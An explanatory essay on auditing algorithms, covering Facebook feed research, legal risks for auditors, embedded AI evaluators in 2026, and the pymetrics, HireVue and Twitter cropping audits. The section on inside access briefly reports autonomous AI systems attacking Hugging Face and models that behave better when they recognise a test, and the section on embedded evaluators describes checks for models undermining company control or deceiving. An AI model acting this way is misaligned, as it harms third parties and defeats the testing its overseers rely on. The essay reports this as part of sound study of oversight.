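The Markup, a non-profit American newsroom that investigates technology, wanted to know what Facebook showed to different kinds of people. Facebook personalises every feed, so the newsroom decided to pay real users to share theirs. It took ten months and a team to build the system, according to The Markup, which named it Citizen Browser. The system worked as follows:

1. A survey company invited a nationally representative sample of US adults. People who joined gave their age, race, education, location and political leanings.
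2. Each panellist installed an app and signed in to Facebook through a browser that the app controlled.
3. One to three times a day, the app opened four Facebook pages, including the home page and the suggested groups, and saved the code and a screenshot of each.
4. Software removed names, photos, comments and other identifying details. Nobody looked at the raw files, which the system deleted after a month.
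5. Journalists compared the remaining links, advertisements and recommended groups across different types of panellist.

The panel had more than 1,000 members, but about 95% of the people the survey company approached did not join. Many did not trust an outsider's app on their computer, even though The Markup had paid a security firm to check it. Others couldn't take part because the app didn't run on phones. This excluded a larger share of Black and Hispanic people than of white people, since about a quarter of Black and Hispanic households relied on smartphones for internet access, compared with 12% of white households.

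The resulting panel did not closely resemble the country's population. Of the panellists who voted in the 2020 presidential election, 31% chose Donald Trump, compared with 46.9% of all voters. Only 16% of the panel had no education beyond high school, compared with 38% of adults nationally.

How much the panel's makeup matters depends on the claim. In January 2021 The Markup compared the news stories about the Capitol riot that Facebook had shown to Trump and Biden voters on the panel, and found that very few had reached both groups. With so few Trump voters, some stories would have reached none of them by chance. Trump voters who let a newsroom watch their feeds may also differ from those who refused. Even a perfect panel could not have shown whether Facebook's algorithm had separated the two groups or they had separated themselves by following different people and pages. The Markup acknowledged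 that it could not determine why Facebook showed a particular item unless Facebook gave a reason, as it did for advertisements.

Digiday's *The Markup and Mozilla will track Facebook tracking its (opted-in) users* reports that the project also showed Facebook still recommending political groups after it had promised to stop. This finding is much harder to dispute, because examples from real feeds are enough to refute the promise, whether or not the panel is representative. They don't show how common the recommendations were across Facebook.

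Citizen Browser also had the common problem of software breaking, because Facebook constantly changed its design and tested different versions on different users. The Markup wrote separate programs to read each version and warned that these programs might still miss some data. Digiday reports that a later change to Facebook's code made collection difficult for a time.

### Legal risk

Websites commonly forbid scraping and fake accounts in their terms of service, and auditors in the United States feared that breaking those terms might be a crime. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), an anti-hacking law from 1986, punishes people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed the access they have, and it contains no clear exemption for public-interest research. If a site's terms decide what is authorised, a researcher with a fake account could count as a hacker. A journalist interviewed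 for *Who Audits the Auditors?* named the law as probably the biggest barrier to the work. A journalist in Ojewale and colleagues' study, who may be the same person, called the amount of legal work needed to launch a single tool "insane".

The American Civil Liberties Union challenged the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) on behalf of researchers, including Wilson and Mislove, who wanted to test job sites for discrimination with fictitious accounts. In 2020, in *Sandvig v. Barr*, a federal judge ruled that their plan would not violate the CFAA. Other courts did not have to follow that ruling, so this kind of testing still carried legal risk.

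The criminal risk has since shrunk. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people do not break the CFAA merely by using information they are entitled to access for a forbidden purpose. It left open whether a contract, without any technical barrier, can put information off limits. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), a federal appeals court found that scraping pages open to everyone probably does not violate the CFAA. That year the Department of Justice told prosecutors not to bring charges just because somebody had broken a website's terms, and gave fictional accounts on hiring and housing sites as an example. A later administration can withdraw that policy.

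LinkedIn later won a ruling that hiQ had breached its user agreement, so an American auditor who scrapes public pages may still face a civil lawsuit, though they are unlikely to go to prison. The law is less certain for pages behind a login.

A platform can also act against auditors without going to court. Researchers at New York University ran Ad Observer, a browser extension that volunteers installed to share the advertisements Facebook showed them. Facebook demanded that the researchers end the project shortly before the 2020 election, and in 2021 it disabled their accounts. It suggested at first that a privacy agreement with the Federal Trade Commission, a US regulator, had required it to disable them. The Commission called this inaccurate, and Facebook backed away from the claim. The volunteers' consent to share their data did not protect the researchers, who depended on Facebook for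 their accounts.

Raji and colleagues compared audit systems across several industries, and they list access and legal immunity among the privileges a well-designed system can give auditors. The European Union's Digital Services Act now grants some access. Very large platforms must let qualifying researchers use publicly available data, and since October 2025 researchers approved by a national regulator have been able to request non-public data to study certain risks to society. These rules cover large online platforms and search engines, so they don't help an auditor who wants to test an employer's hiring software.

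The journalist who complained about legal work expected little from these rules and would have preferred an exemption from the CFAA. In the journalist's experience, platforms that had to provide an API had always found a way to make it useless for real accountability. This view has some support. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

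### Was inside access necessary?

The same journalist told Ojewale and colleagues that auditors shouldn't be so eager to get inside a company. The journalist said inside access "can actually be a trap" because a guest sees only a little of what goes on, while anybody can study the outputs, which are what affect people's lives.

Most respondents to the 2021 survey rejected a strong version of this view, the statement that bias audits should focus on outcomes and that code and methodology are not important. Only 33% of first-party and 38% of third-party auditors rejected it. The other auditors did not necessarily think code was unimportant, because the statement combined two claims and they could have agreed with only the first. Some may also have been undecided.

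The first-party auditors had the code, so limited access can't explain their answers. They may have learned that the code reveals little, since the code for a machine-learning system mostly describes how the developers trained the model. An auditor still has to run the model to see which people it rejects.

The journalist's argument is convincing for harms that show up in outputs. If a hiring tool rejects equally qualified women more often than men, the result is unfair whatever the code looks like. The argument is much weaker when the auditor wants to know the cause or find a fault before it hurts anyone. Diakopoulos argues that the level of access should match the question. For instance, access to a language model's parameters helps an auditor learn whether a customer could remove its safeguards by training it further.

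Recent incidents have strengthened the case for auditing AI systems from inside the company. In 2026 autonomous systems from OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders could not have caught the problem by testing the finished model, as they usually did, because it arose much earlier in development. A company may also use a dangerous model internally for months before release, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. Apollo tests AI models and was already preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it had an interest in the conclusion, but journalists and other outsiders do need some access from the company to study a model that has not been released.

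### Embedded evaluators in 2026

Two of the leading developers have begun to let outside evaluators work within the company. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, Anthropic announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it was commercially sensitive or useful to malicious actors, so it wanted evaluators to see the evidence and report their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members, who use the company's equipment and workspace. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) notes that Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require redactions.

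*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and they can't judge whether METR interpreted it correctly.

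OpenAI followed on 16 November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations working on different terms: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to undermine the company's control over them, including during training and internal use. Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

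Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has a narrower assignment. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms in unusual detail. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff will review OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception. They can use a handful of models and read the models' unedited written reasoning. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for further access, but Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI refused. Transluce accepts no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs.

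Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI has the right to request redactions of non-public information. Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Its staff will have access to at least one such model, so they could find the kind of hidden risk that Apollo described and be unable to tell the public. They could tell the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full report.

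OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its access is not comparable. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. She considers interviews important because employees "tell you what you're missing". OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

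## What do the few published industry audits show?

Clients kept most auditors' reports private, but three audits from 2020 and 2021 became public in enough detail to examine. The hiring-software company pymetrics hired academics, who inspected its code. HireVue, which sells video interviewing software, hired the consultancy ORCAA, which relied on documents and interviews. Twitter's own staff tested the software that cropped users' photos.

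### Inspecting the code at pymetrics

pymetrics screens job applicants with games. As Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, explain, an employer typically has 50 to 100 of its best current staff play twelve games, and pymetrics trains a model to recognise applicants who play like them. Before release, a data scientist tests the model on a separate set of players, usually more than 10,000, who have stated their sex and ethnicity. If the impact ratio is below 0.8, the company has to find another model or abandon the project.

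The auditors, a team from Northeastern University, checked whether pymetrics did this. They examined whether the code calculated the ratio correctly, whether the models used sex or ethnicity as inputs, whether anyone could get round the test, whether staff had safeguards against mistakes, and whether data preparation could distort the result.

The auditors of pymetrics had far more access than most contractors get. In summer 2020 they examined eight of the company's Jupyter notebooks, seven of them from completed client projects. Only one notebook came with its data, and they focused mostly on that one. The company picked five of the others at random from recent projects, so the auditors had to trust that the selection was random. They also watched a data scientist build and release a model, to check that the company used the code they had read.

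To test the safeguards, the auditors acted as a dishonest employer who wanted pymetrics to approve a biased model. Such an employer might submit games played only by staff from one demographic group, or have one person play 50 times and present the results as those of 50 employees, with invented performance data. The auditors manipulated the staff data to imitate these tactics. The software never let a biased model through; it either found an unbiased one or could not find any that passed.

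The code calculated the ratio correctly for all seven groups, and the models did not use sex or ethnicity as inputs. However, the software did not prevent a data scientist from skipping the bias test and releasing the model. To guard against this, pymetrics relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist. The auditors considered this reasonable protection.

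The auditors also found that some groups had more missing game data than others. pymetrics filled the gaps with the median value, which might not suit every group. When the auditors filled the gaps by other methods, the model still satisfied the four-fifths rule, even if an employer accepted only the top 20% of players.

The bias test uses past players and assumes that they resemble the people who apply for a particular job. The auditors could not verify this important assumption. Figures from pymetrics on its players' countries and the jobs its models covered gave them some reassurance. The company said it also retested models on real applicants after release, but the audit did not cover this.

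The auditors also did not examine results for combined categories, such as Black women, or test whether the games predict job performance. The second omission is serious, because software that picked applicants at random would also satisfy the four-fifths rule if enough people applied. The audit is good evidence that pymetrics ran the test it advertised, but it doesn't show that those who passed were better candidates than those who failed.

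### Was the pymetrics audit independent?

pymetrics paid for the audit, and Wilson and colleagues took several precautions. The money went to the university as a grant, and all of it arrived before they delivered their findings. They did not tell the company which tests they planned. They could publish unfavourable results after giving pymetrics 30 days to fix any problem. Wilson, in *Algorithm Audits*, published the contract, the budget and his agreement not to work for a competitor.

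The auditors alone wrote the final report, *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, although they redacted one section at the company's request. The later conference paper had eight authors. Four worked for pymetrics, including its chief executive, who was listed last. The paper states that pymetrics did not write or alter the methods or results.

Wilson and colleagues defend accepting payment for their audit. They argue that if only unpaid audits counted as objective, many academics and journalists could not afford to do them, and graduate students would have to work for nothing. They call their work a "cooperative audit" because it fits neither the usual idea of an internal audit nor that of an external one.

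The audit drew criticism beyond the open letter about the "third-party" label. In *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference*, Young, Katell and Krafft (2022) object that pymetrics set the scope and later advertised its product as "independently audited". They add that Wilson sat on the conference's executive committee when the conference accepted the paper. They compare the case with medicine, where studies funded by drug companies can use sound methods and still mislead, because the companies choose what to study and which results to publish. They think Wilson and his co-authors would probably not have submitted the paper if the results had contradicted pymetrics.

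The precautions are a good answer to the suspicion that pymetrics bought a favourable result, but a weaker one to the complaint about scope, since the auditors agreed in advance not to question the four-fifths rule or the choice of groups. The auditors were also allowed, but not obliged, to publish a failure. The contract required only a report for pymetrics to give its clients, and the two sides agreed on the joint paper after the audit was over. Nobody can know what would have happened if pymetrics had failed. The audit was wrongly called "third-party" and was in fact a second-party audit with unusually strong protections.

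Its findings also apply only to the summer of 2020. BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2023) describes a later audit of the platform by another auditor, carried out when New York City began to require audits of hiring software.

### ORCAA's interviews about HireVue

In April and May 2020, ORCAA audited one use of HireVue's software, a ready-made assessment for early-career candidates. The software scored recorded answers and games for eight qualities, such as adaptability, and ranked the candidates. The top candidates got an in-person interview, the bottom ones were rejected, and a person reviewed the rest.

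ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) calls the process "an extended conversation". ORCAA read HireVue's documents, then asked stakeholders how the software could fail them. The stakeholders included several HireVue teams, a client, a fairness researcher, and organisations representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates. ORCAA arranged the answers in an "ethical matrix", a grid of people and concerns, and discussed with HireVue which concerns were most urgent. HireVue then drew up tasks to address them.

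This process uncovered a problem that a check of the final scores could easily have missed. HireVue had a person score about 5% of videos because they contained too little speech, and the share differed between ethnic groups. The main cause was very short answers, such as "I don't know", which minority candidates gave more often. HireVue changed the software to score these answers automatically, and the difference disappeared. ORCAA does not report what scores the short answers received. If they were low, the change may have equalised the rate of human review without helping minority candidates.

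Other concerns led to plans for further work. HireVue had compared the scores of native and non-native English speakers but had not yet looked at regional accents. It also found signs that some groups were more likely to abandon an assessment.

ORCAA concluded that the assessments worked as advertised on fairness and bias, and that HireVue made sure each one met the main legal standard for race, ethnicity, gender and age. ORCAA's report describes HireVue's tests but gives no results for any group. HireVue refused to release an assessment only if the gap between groups was both large and statistically significant. It could therefore have released the hypothetical hiring tool described earlier, which had an impact ratio of 0.75 and a gap just short of significance, but it would have advised clients not to use the tool to reject anyone.

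ORCAA also checked that the software's scores matched those of trained human reviewers or of psychometric tests. This is limited evidence of fairness, because if reviewers marked down certain accents, software that did the same would pass. ORCAA acknowledges that it accepted HireVue's word on whether the company had made the promised changes, and that it did not examine assessments built for individual clients.

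In Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*, the policy researcher Alex Engler writes that ORCAA did not analyse HireVue's data independently or evaluate its models directly. In HR Brew's *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* (2022), HireVue's chief data scientist, Lindsey Zuloaga, says that the company did not restrict ORCAA and supplied every analysis ORCAA requested. Both accounts can be true if HireVue's own staff ran the analyses. In that case, the main limit was ORCAA's method, not a refusal by the company.

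### How HireVue described the audit

In a press release on 12 January, HireVue (2021) quoted ORCAA as concluding that "[HireVue] assessments work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". In ORCAA's report, the sentence begins "The assessments" and refers to the ready-made assessments that ORCAA audited. The bracketed word makes the conclusion seem to cover everything HireVue sold.

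The next sentence of the press release did say that ORCAA had examined an assessment for early-career candidates, but it called this "a representative use case". ORCAA had written that the case was "not necessarily common or representative of HireVue's business overall".

Zuloaga defended the description in The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021). She said that ORCAA had asked to focus on one use, and that the use chosen overlapped substantially with the assessments most candidates took. This may be true, but it was HireVue's opinion, and the press release presented it alongside ORCAA's findings.

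Readers could not easily correct the impression. HireVue offered the report on its website, but people had to sign a legal agreement before they could read its eight pages, according to VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed*. In a Fast Company article that Low (2021) reposted as *The Reason Auditors Are Struggling To Hold AI Accountable*, Engler wrote that he would have quoted the report but had been forced to agree not to share it. HireVue considered itself transparent because anyone could obtain the document.

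Engler's main criticism was that the audit had not covered the features people objected to most, facial analysis and predictions of job performance. The same press release announced that HireVue had removed facial analysis from new assessments, though some older ones still used it. HireVue had started to phase it out before the audit, but announcing the two together could give the impression that the audit had prompted the change or cleared the technology.

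Engler also blamed incentives. HireVue was paying ORCAA, and an algorithm auditor who missed discrimination faced little of the legal or reputational risk that a financial auditor would. He noted that academics with other income did the more thorough of the two hiring audits. Two cases are too few to show that money explains the difference, particularly since ORCAA aimed to learn how the software affected people, while the academics aimed to check code. Engler accepted that ORCAA's audit may have helped HireVue improve.

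### Twitter's photo cropping

In 2018, Twitter started cropping photos with software that predicted where people would look first and centred the crop there. In September 2020, users posted examples in which the software had centred the crop on a white face rather than a Black one.

In *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come*, Twitter responded that its analyses had not shown racial or gender bias. These analyses used 200 trials for each pair of groups, which was too few to detect a small bias reliably. Chance alone can move a result from a test of that size by about seven percentage points either way. If the software chose white people 54% of the time, such a test would detect the bias only about one time in five.

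Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021), in *Image Cropping on Twitter*, ran a much larger test. All three worked at Twitter, so they had access to the model itself. They collected photos of celebrities from Wikidata, a public database. For each pair of groups, they placed two randomly chosen photos side by side and recorded which person the software selected, repeating this 10,000 times. The table combines their figures with those in Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021). The last column divides the smaller share by the larger.

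| Comparison | Share of choices | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 58% to 42% | 0.72 |
| White and Black people | 54% to 46% | 0.85 |
| White and Black women | 57% to 43% | 0.75 |
| White and Black men | 52% to 48% | 0.92 |
| White women and Black men | 63.5% to 36.5% | 0.57 |

Twitter's summary makes the gaps look smaller by reporting each as a distance from 50%. Its "8% difference" in favour of women means that the software chose women 58% of the time and men 42%. Yee and colleagues do not say how large a gap would be unacceptable. If they had used the four-fifths threshold from employment law, the overall comparison of white and Black people would have passed but the comparison of white and Black women would have failed, so someone who measured race alone would have missed the failure.

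The paper gives a margin of error of one percentage point. That margin covers only the random pairing of the photos, not the choice of photos, and there were just 213 of white women. A standard formula for comparing two sets of ranked scores, which fits this case roughly, gives a more realistic margin:

margin = 1.96 × √((*n*₁ + *n*₂ + 1) / (12 × *n*₁ × *n*₂))

Here *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of photos in the two groups. The margin is about 4.5 points for white and Black women (213 and 621 photos) and 2.8 points for white and Black men (606 and 1,348). The seven-point gap from parity among women is therefore probably real, but the two-point gap among men could be due to chance in which photos the researchers had.

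The cause was also uncertain. When Yee and colleagues scored each photo separately instead of joining photos in pairs, the preference for white men became a preference for Black men, and the preference for white women shrank. The preference for women over men remained. Most of the photos had dark backgrounds, so the software may have responded to the contrast with lighter skin. This explanation fits a Twitter user's informal test, which had found a preference for Black faces on white backgrounds, but the researchers call it speculative. They did not study whether the training data, which recorded where people looked in pictures, contributed to the bias. *Auditing saliency cropping algorithms*, an outside study of the same model, notes that Twitter's descriptions of that data are inconsistent.

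Users had also complained that the software cropped photos to women's bodies. Yee and colleagues examined 100 photos of men and 100 of women, and found that the crop missed the head in at most three photos in each group, usually because of something like a number on a sports shirt. With samples this small, the true rate could be as high as 8%. The researchers acknowledge that a woman whose head is missing from a preview may reasonably object, whatever the reason for the crop.

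The researchers recommended that Twitter remove automatic cropping. They argued that equal rates across groups would not have solved the problem, because software can't understand what a picture means to the person who posts it. Twitter began to show standard photos in full on its mobile apps, first in a trial in March 2021 and then for everyone in May. The study was probably not the only reason, since Twitter had promised in October 2020, before the results were out, to rely less on automatic cropping. Cropping was also only a convenience, so Twitter could drop it more easily than pymetrics could have dropped candidate screening.

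### The bias bounty

In Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes of Twitter's decision to open up its image cropping* (2021), Kyra Yee called the study "pretty limited in scope" and said it had reduced race to Black and white. Twitter therefore invited outsiders to look for what its staff had missed. Rumman Chowdhury, who led its machine-learning ethics team, got the idea at DEF CON, a hacking conference. Software companies have long paid "bug bounties" to people who report security flaws, and Twitter similarly offered prizes for evidence of bias and other harms. The contest ran from 30 July to 6 August, according to Twitter's *Algorithmic bias bounty challenge* (2021).

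Judges awarded different points for different kinds of harm and considered how well entrants explained why a harm mattered. Twitter's *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge* describes the results. The winner altered faces and showed that the cropping software tended to favour slimmer, younger, more feminine and lighter-skinned ones. The runner-up found that it rarely chose people with white hair, and also studied group photos that included people with disabilities. The third-place entrant found that it favoured English over Arabic script in memes. Another entrant showed that users could avoid the cropping by adding a simple border to a picture.

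In just over a week, the contest drew attention to age, weight, disability and language, none of which Twitter's study had measured. Some of the successful entrants had no expertise in machine learning. A contest like this can show that a problem exists but not how often it occurs, because entrants look for striking examples and choose their own methods.

AlgorithmWatch's *Twitter's algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward* criticised Twitter for choosing a relatively unimportant algorithm, which anyone could already have tested by posting pictures from a dummy account. Twitter did not open the software that ranked posts or matched users with advertisements. Five winners shared $7,000 in prizes. By then Twitter had already stopped using the cropping software for most photos on its mobile apps, so bad publicity about it would have done the company little harm.

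### What each method could detect

The auditors used such different methods that one team could easily have missed what another found.

| Possible fault | Code inspection (pymetrics) | Interviews and documents (HireVue) | Large-scale output test (Twitter) |
|---|---|---|---|
| An error in the code of the bias test | Yes | No | Not applicable |
| Staff can skip the bias test | Yes | Only if somebody mentions it | Not applicable |
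| The software favours one group | Yes, on the company's test data | Only from the company's own figures | Yes, on the chosen photos |
| Some people can't use the software or give up | No | Yes | No |
| The software's purpose is itself unsound | Outside the agreed scope | Only if somebody objects | Not from the numbers alone |

A company that wanted to find most of its problems would need to combine audit methods. If pymetrics had hired ORCAA, interviews might have revealed that some applicants found the games confusing, but nobody would have tried to trick the model with false data. The Northeastern team could have checked HireVue's impact ratios themselves if they had audited the company, but they might not have asked what happened to people who said "I don't know".

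Yee and colleagues questioned the purpose of the software in a written argument that drew on research about race and gender, not through their measurements. The hiring audits contain no similar argument, although whether a game or a video can reveal a person's adaptability is at least as doubtful as whether software can find the best way to crop an image.

### How an audit becomes audit washing

Audit washing can occur even when an audit's findings are accurate. ORCAA's report on HireVue states its limits clearly, and a careful reader would not conclude from it that all of the company's products were free of bias. The press release was misleading because it broadened the report's narrow conclusion and described the case as representative, which ORCAA had declined to do. The confidentiality agreement then made it harder for critics to print the report's conclusion alongside the press release's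 version. Liz O'Sullivan, co-founder of the monitoring company Arthur, told The Markup that by turning ORCAA's work into marketing, HireVue was "undermining the legitimacy of the whole field".

The charge against pymetrics is weaker. The auditors tested what they said they had tested, published their contract and listed their omissions at length. The label "independently audited" misled people, since an employer who read it would not have guessed that the company had paid for the work, agreed on the scope and co-written the paper. An employer might also think that passing the four-fifths rule proved the games were a good way to choose staff, which the auditors expressly did not claim.

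Mona Sloane, a researcher at New York University, told Tech Monitor she worries that audits can legitimise harmful technology by distracting people from its underlying assumptions. For example, when an auditor reports that a system scores faces equally across groups, readers may accept that faces reveal something about ability. A more rigorous bias test would make this worse, because a stronger result would make that bad assumption more credible.

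### Why published audits are unrepresentative

These three audits can't show what a typical audit was like, because companies had several chances to keep an unflattering one from the public. The first was to decline the audit. Cathy O'Neil, ORCAA's founder, told The Markup that she most often lost work because lawyers feared an audit would find a problem that the company couldn't fix and could no longer claim not to know about. Companies that expected bad news were therefore less likely to hire her.

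The company then helped choose what the auditor would examine and usually decided whether anyone else would see the result. The Markup reports that nondisclosure agreements covered almost all audit reports. Chowdhury, who had founded an auditing company before joining Twitter, said she had turned down work when clients insisted on reviewing her findings before publication.

Published audits can give a misleading picture if companies are more likely to publish favourable ones. Suppose auditors complete 100 audits, of which 40 are favourable and 60 find serious problems. If companies publish half of the favourable audits and one in 20 of the others, the public sees 20 favourable audits and three unfavourable ones. About 87% of the published audits would be favourable, compared with 40% of all the audits completed.

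The three companies also had particular reasons to publish. pymetrics marketed its software partly as fair. Wilson and colleagues say that their audit succeeded largely because the company already had documented practices that they could check, whereas many of the clients Schiff's interviewees described had no list of their models. HireVue had faced years of criticism over facial analysis. Twitter published an unfavourable result, but only after its users had made the problem public and the company had promised to share what it found.

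## Did auditors do what they said a good audit requires?

Auditors who answered the 2021 survey valued several practices that few of them could show they followed. *Who Audits the Auditors?*, which reports the survey, concludes that what auditors considered important did not match what they did. Four comparisons from the survey help to test this conclusion.

| Practice | What people said | What the survey found about practice |
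|---|---|---|
| Intersectional analysis | 65% of auditors reported doing it | Age, sex, and race or ethnicity were the only categories that more than half considered |
| Involving people at risk of harm | 41% of auditors called it critical | Two auditors (4%) linked to documents that showed it |
| Using harm incident reports | All respondents together ranked a reporting system third of 13 priorities for regulation | 35% of auditors did not know of such reports or did not use them, and 30% did not treat them as critical |
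| Qualitative assessment | More than three-quarters of respondents thought a good audit needs it | 77% of auditors assessed accuracy and fairness, but only 51% assessed the company and its engineering process |

### Intersectional analysis

The figures on intersectional analysis are compatible, since an auditor who considers only race and sex can still measure results for Black women. The short list of common categories is harder to reconcile with the 74% of auditors who said they looked beyond legally protected categories. Both could be true if auditors added different categories, such as income or language, and no single addition reached a majority.

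In their results, Costanza-Chock and colleagues describe the 65% as the share of auditors who reported doing intersectional analysis, but in their discussion they describe it as the share who expressed interest in it. Too few auditors shared an example for readers to check which description is right.

Staff at pymetrics gave two reasons for not doing more. One was the small samples discussed earlier. The other, from chief executive Frida Polli, was legal. US law restricts both disparate impact and disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. Polli feared that correcting an algorithm for a combined group might break the rule on disparate treatment, because the combination is "not a protected class".

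She objects to changing the algorithm. A company could calculate an impact ratio for Black women without changing the model, but it would have a record of a gap that its lawyers might not let it fix. Liz O'Sullivan, who ran the audit company Parity at the time, said many legal teams felt safer not knowing how much their models discriminated. A company whose lawyers feel that way has a reason to avoid the calculation even when it has enough data.

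### Involving people at risk

Of the 46 auditors who answered the question, 19 said it was critical to involve the people most at risk of harm. O'Sullivan called signals from data "almost the least interesting thing" in an audit, because harm happens in the real world and auditors can't understand it without interviewing users. But only two auditors linked to a description of their methods that showed them involving the people most at risk.

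The 4% figure is easy to misread as the share of auditors who involved anyone. Costanza-Chock and colleagues say that they can't tell why auditors gave so few examples, and that client confidentiality may be one reason. Their other figures make this explanation quite plausible. They asked 43 auditors for a link to their audit process, and only seven gave a link to any documentation at all. If the 19 auditors who called involvement critical had all practised it, and had shared documents at the same rate as everyone else, the expected number of links would be

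19 × 7/43 ≈ 3

The survey found two auditors who showed that they had involved the people at risk. If both were among the seven who shared any documents, that is 29%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 8% to 64%. The 41% who called this involvement critical is well within that range. The missing documents therefore mainly show that auditors rarely shared documents, and are almost no evidence that they neglected the people at risk.

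Better evidence comes from interviews in which Schiff and colleagues asked auditors in 2022 which groups they considered important or dealt with during an audit. The researchers withheld the auditors' names, let them redact anything sensitive and did not require documents, so an auditor bound by a confidentiality agreement could still have said, "we interviewed some of the people the system had rejected". Few said anything like it. Auditors mostly named data scientists, engineers and technology leads, followed in some industries by risk, compliance and legal staff. They mentioned the general public and vulnerable groups far less often, and they had sought out such people themselves in only a few cases.

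Interviewees may have named the people they dealt with most and forgotten a single focus group. The study also left out journalists and campaign groups, whose investigations often start with a complaint. Still, it is reasonable to conclude that in-house and hired auditors did not do everything they said a good audit requires, whatever the reason for the missing documents.

ORCAA's interviews with organisations that represented minority and neuro-atypical candidates, during its audit of HireVue, show that a paid auditor could do otherwise.

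Some practitioners doubted that consultation achieved much. An audit lead at a social media company told Costanza-Chock and colleagues about "lots of feel-good moments in design thinking rooms", which had led to a few product tweaks but never changed a model or its data. An auditor with that experience might sincerely say that involvement is important but still spend the budget on something else.

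### Harm incident reports

A harm incident report records harm that a deployed system is said to have caused. Security teams have long used a similar process for software flaws, in which someone reports a problem and staff verify it and pass serious cases to people who can fix them. Auditors can use harm reports to decide what to investigate. For example, if several blind applicants complained that a timed hiring game had excluded them, an auditor could investigate a problem that impact ratios for race and sex would not reveal.

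The survey asked auditors which description best fitted their approach to these reports. About 16 of the 46 either did not know of them or did not include them in audits. Another 14 or so considered them, but not as a critical part of the process, and the remaining 16 or so presumably did treat them as critical. Costanza-Chock and colleagues write in their discussion that 65% of auditors considered the analysis of real-world harm important in theory. If that figure comes from this question, it includes the 14 or so who said the reports were not critical.

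Lack of access can explain some of these answers, since 18 of 43 auditors said they needed post-deployment harm reports and could not get them. Confidentiality can't explain the answers, because the question was about the auditors' own approach, not their documents.

Many companies may have had few reports of harm to read. Some interviewees said social media was the only place they knew of where anyone monitored reports of AI harm. Polli said people could send pymetrics feedback, "but we don't solicit information". An audit lead at a technology company said the usual method was to search for what people were saying and rely on activists. The audit lead at the social media company had a reporting system but said that having one "doesn't automatically solve the problem".

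Even a good reporting system misses people who don't know software judged them. A rejected applicant who assumes a recruiter read her application has no reason to report an algorithm. Survey respondents seem to have recognised this, because they ranked a duty to notify people about automated decisions one place above incident reporting. Until people are notified, auditors can't conclude from a lack of reports that nobody was harmed.

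### Qualitative assessment

Most survey respondents thought an audit needed both qualitative risk assessment and technical review. Qualitative assessment by the company's own people was necessary, said 79%, and 77% said the same of assessment by outsiders. For technical review, 78% said an audit needed to examine a system's inputs, and 80% said it needed to examine the outputs.

These opinions seem to come from all the respondents, most of whom had never worked on an audit, while the figures on practice come only from auditors. Non-auditors put slightly more emphasis on qualitative work and auditors slightly more on technical work, so some of the apparent gap between opinion and practice is a difference between the two groups. The survey results don't include how many auditors carried out a qualitative risk assessment, and the 51% who examined the company and its engineering process are only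 a rough substitute.

The 2022 interviews suggest that auditors collected qualitative evidence mainly from the client's staff, through the questionnaires and scorecards they used to identify risks. The auditors concentrated on bias, privacy and explainability, three topics for which technical tests exist.

Some auditors were uneasy about this. One in-house auditor in Canada had planned to define fairness, measure it and declare each model fair or unfair, but "abandoned this idea" after reading more about the subject. An American consultant worried that promoting technical tools gives people "this false illusion that we can engineer our way out of these problems".

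### Asking users to audit

Several companies tried to involve outsiders in their audits through user-engaged auditing, in which people who use a product look for harmful behaviour in it, usually with some guidance from the company. Most of this work took place out of public view, but Twitter ran a public bias bounty, and OpenAI later ran a contest for feedback on ChatGPT's problematic answers.

In *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice*, Deng, Shen and colleagues (2022) interviewed 12 practitioners from nine technology companies, all of whom had tried user-engaged auditing. Eleven of them also helped design a model audit report and two possible audit procedures, one led by developers and one by users. The researchers used these drafts to provoke discussion, not as finished methods.

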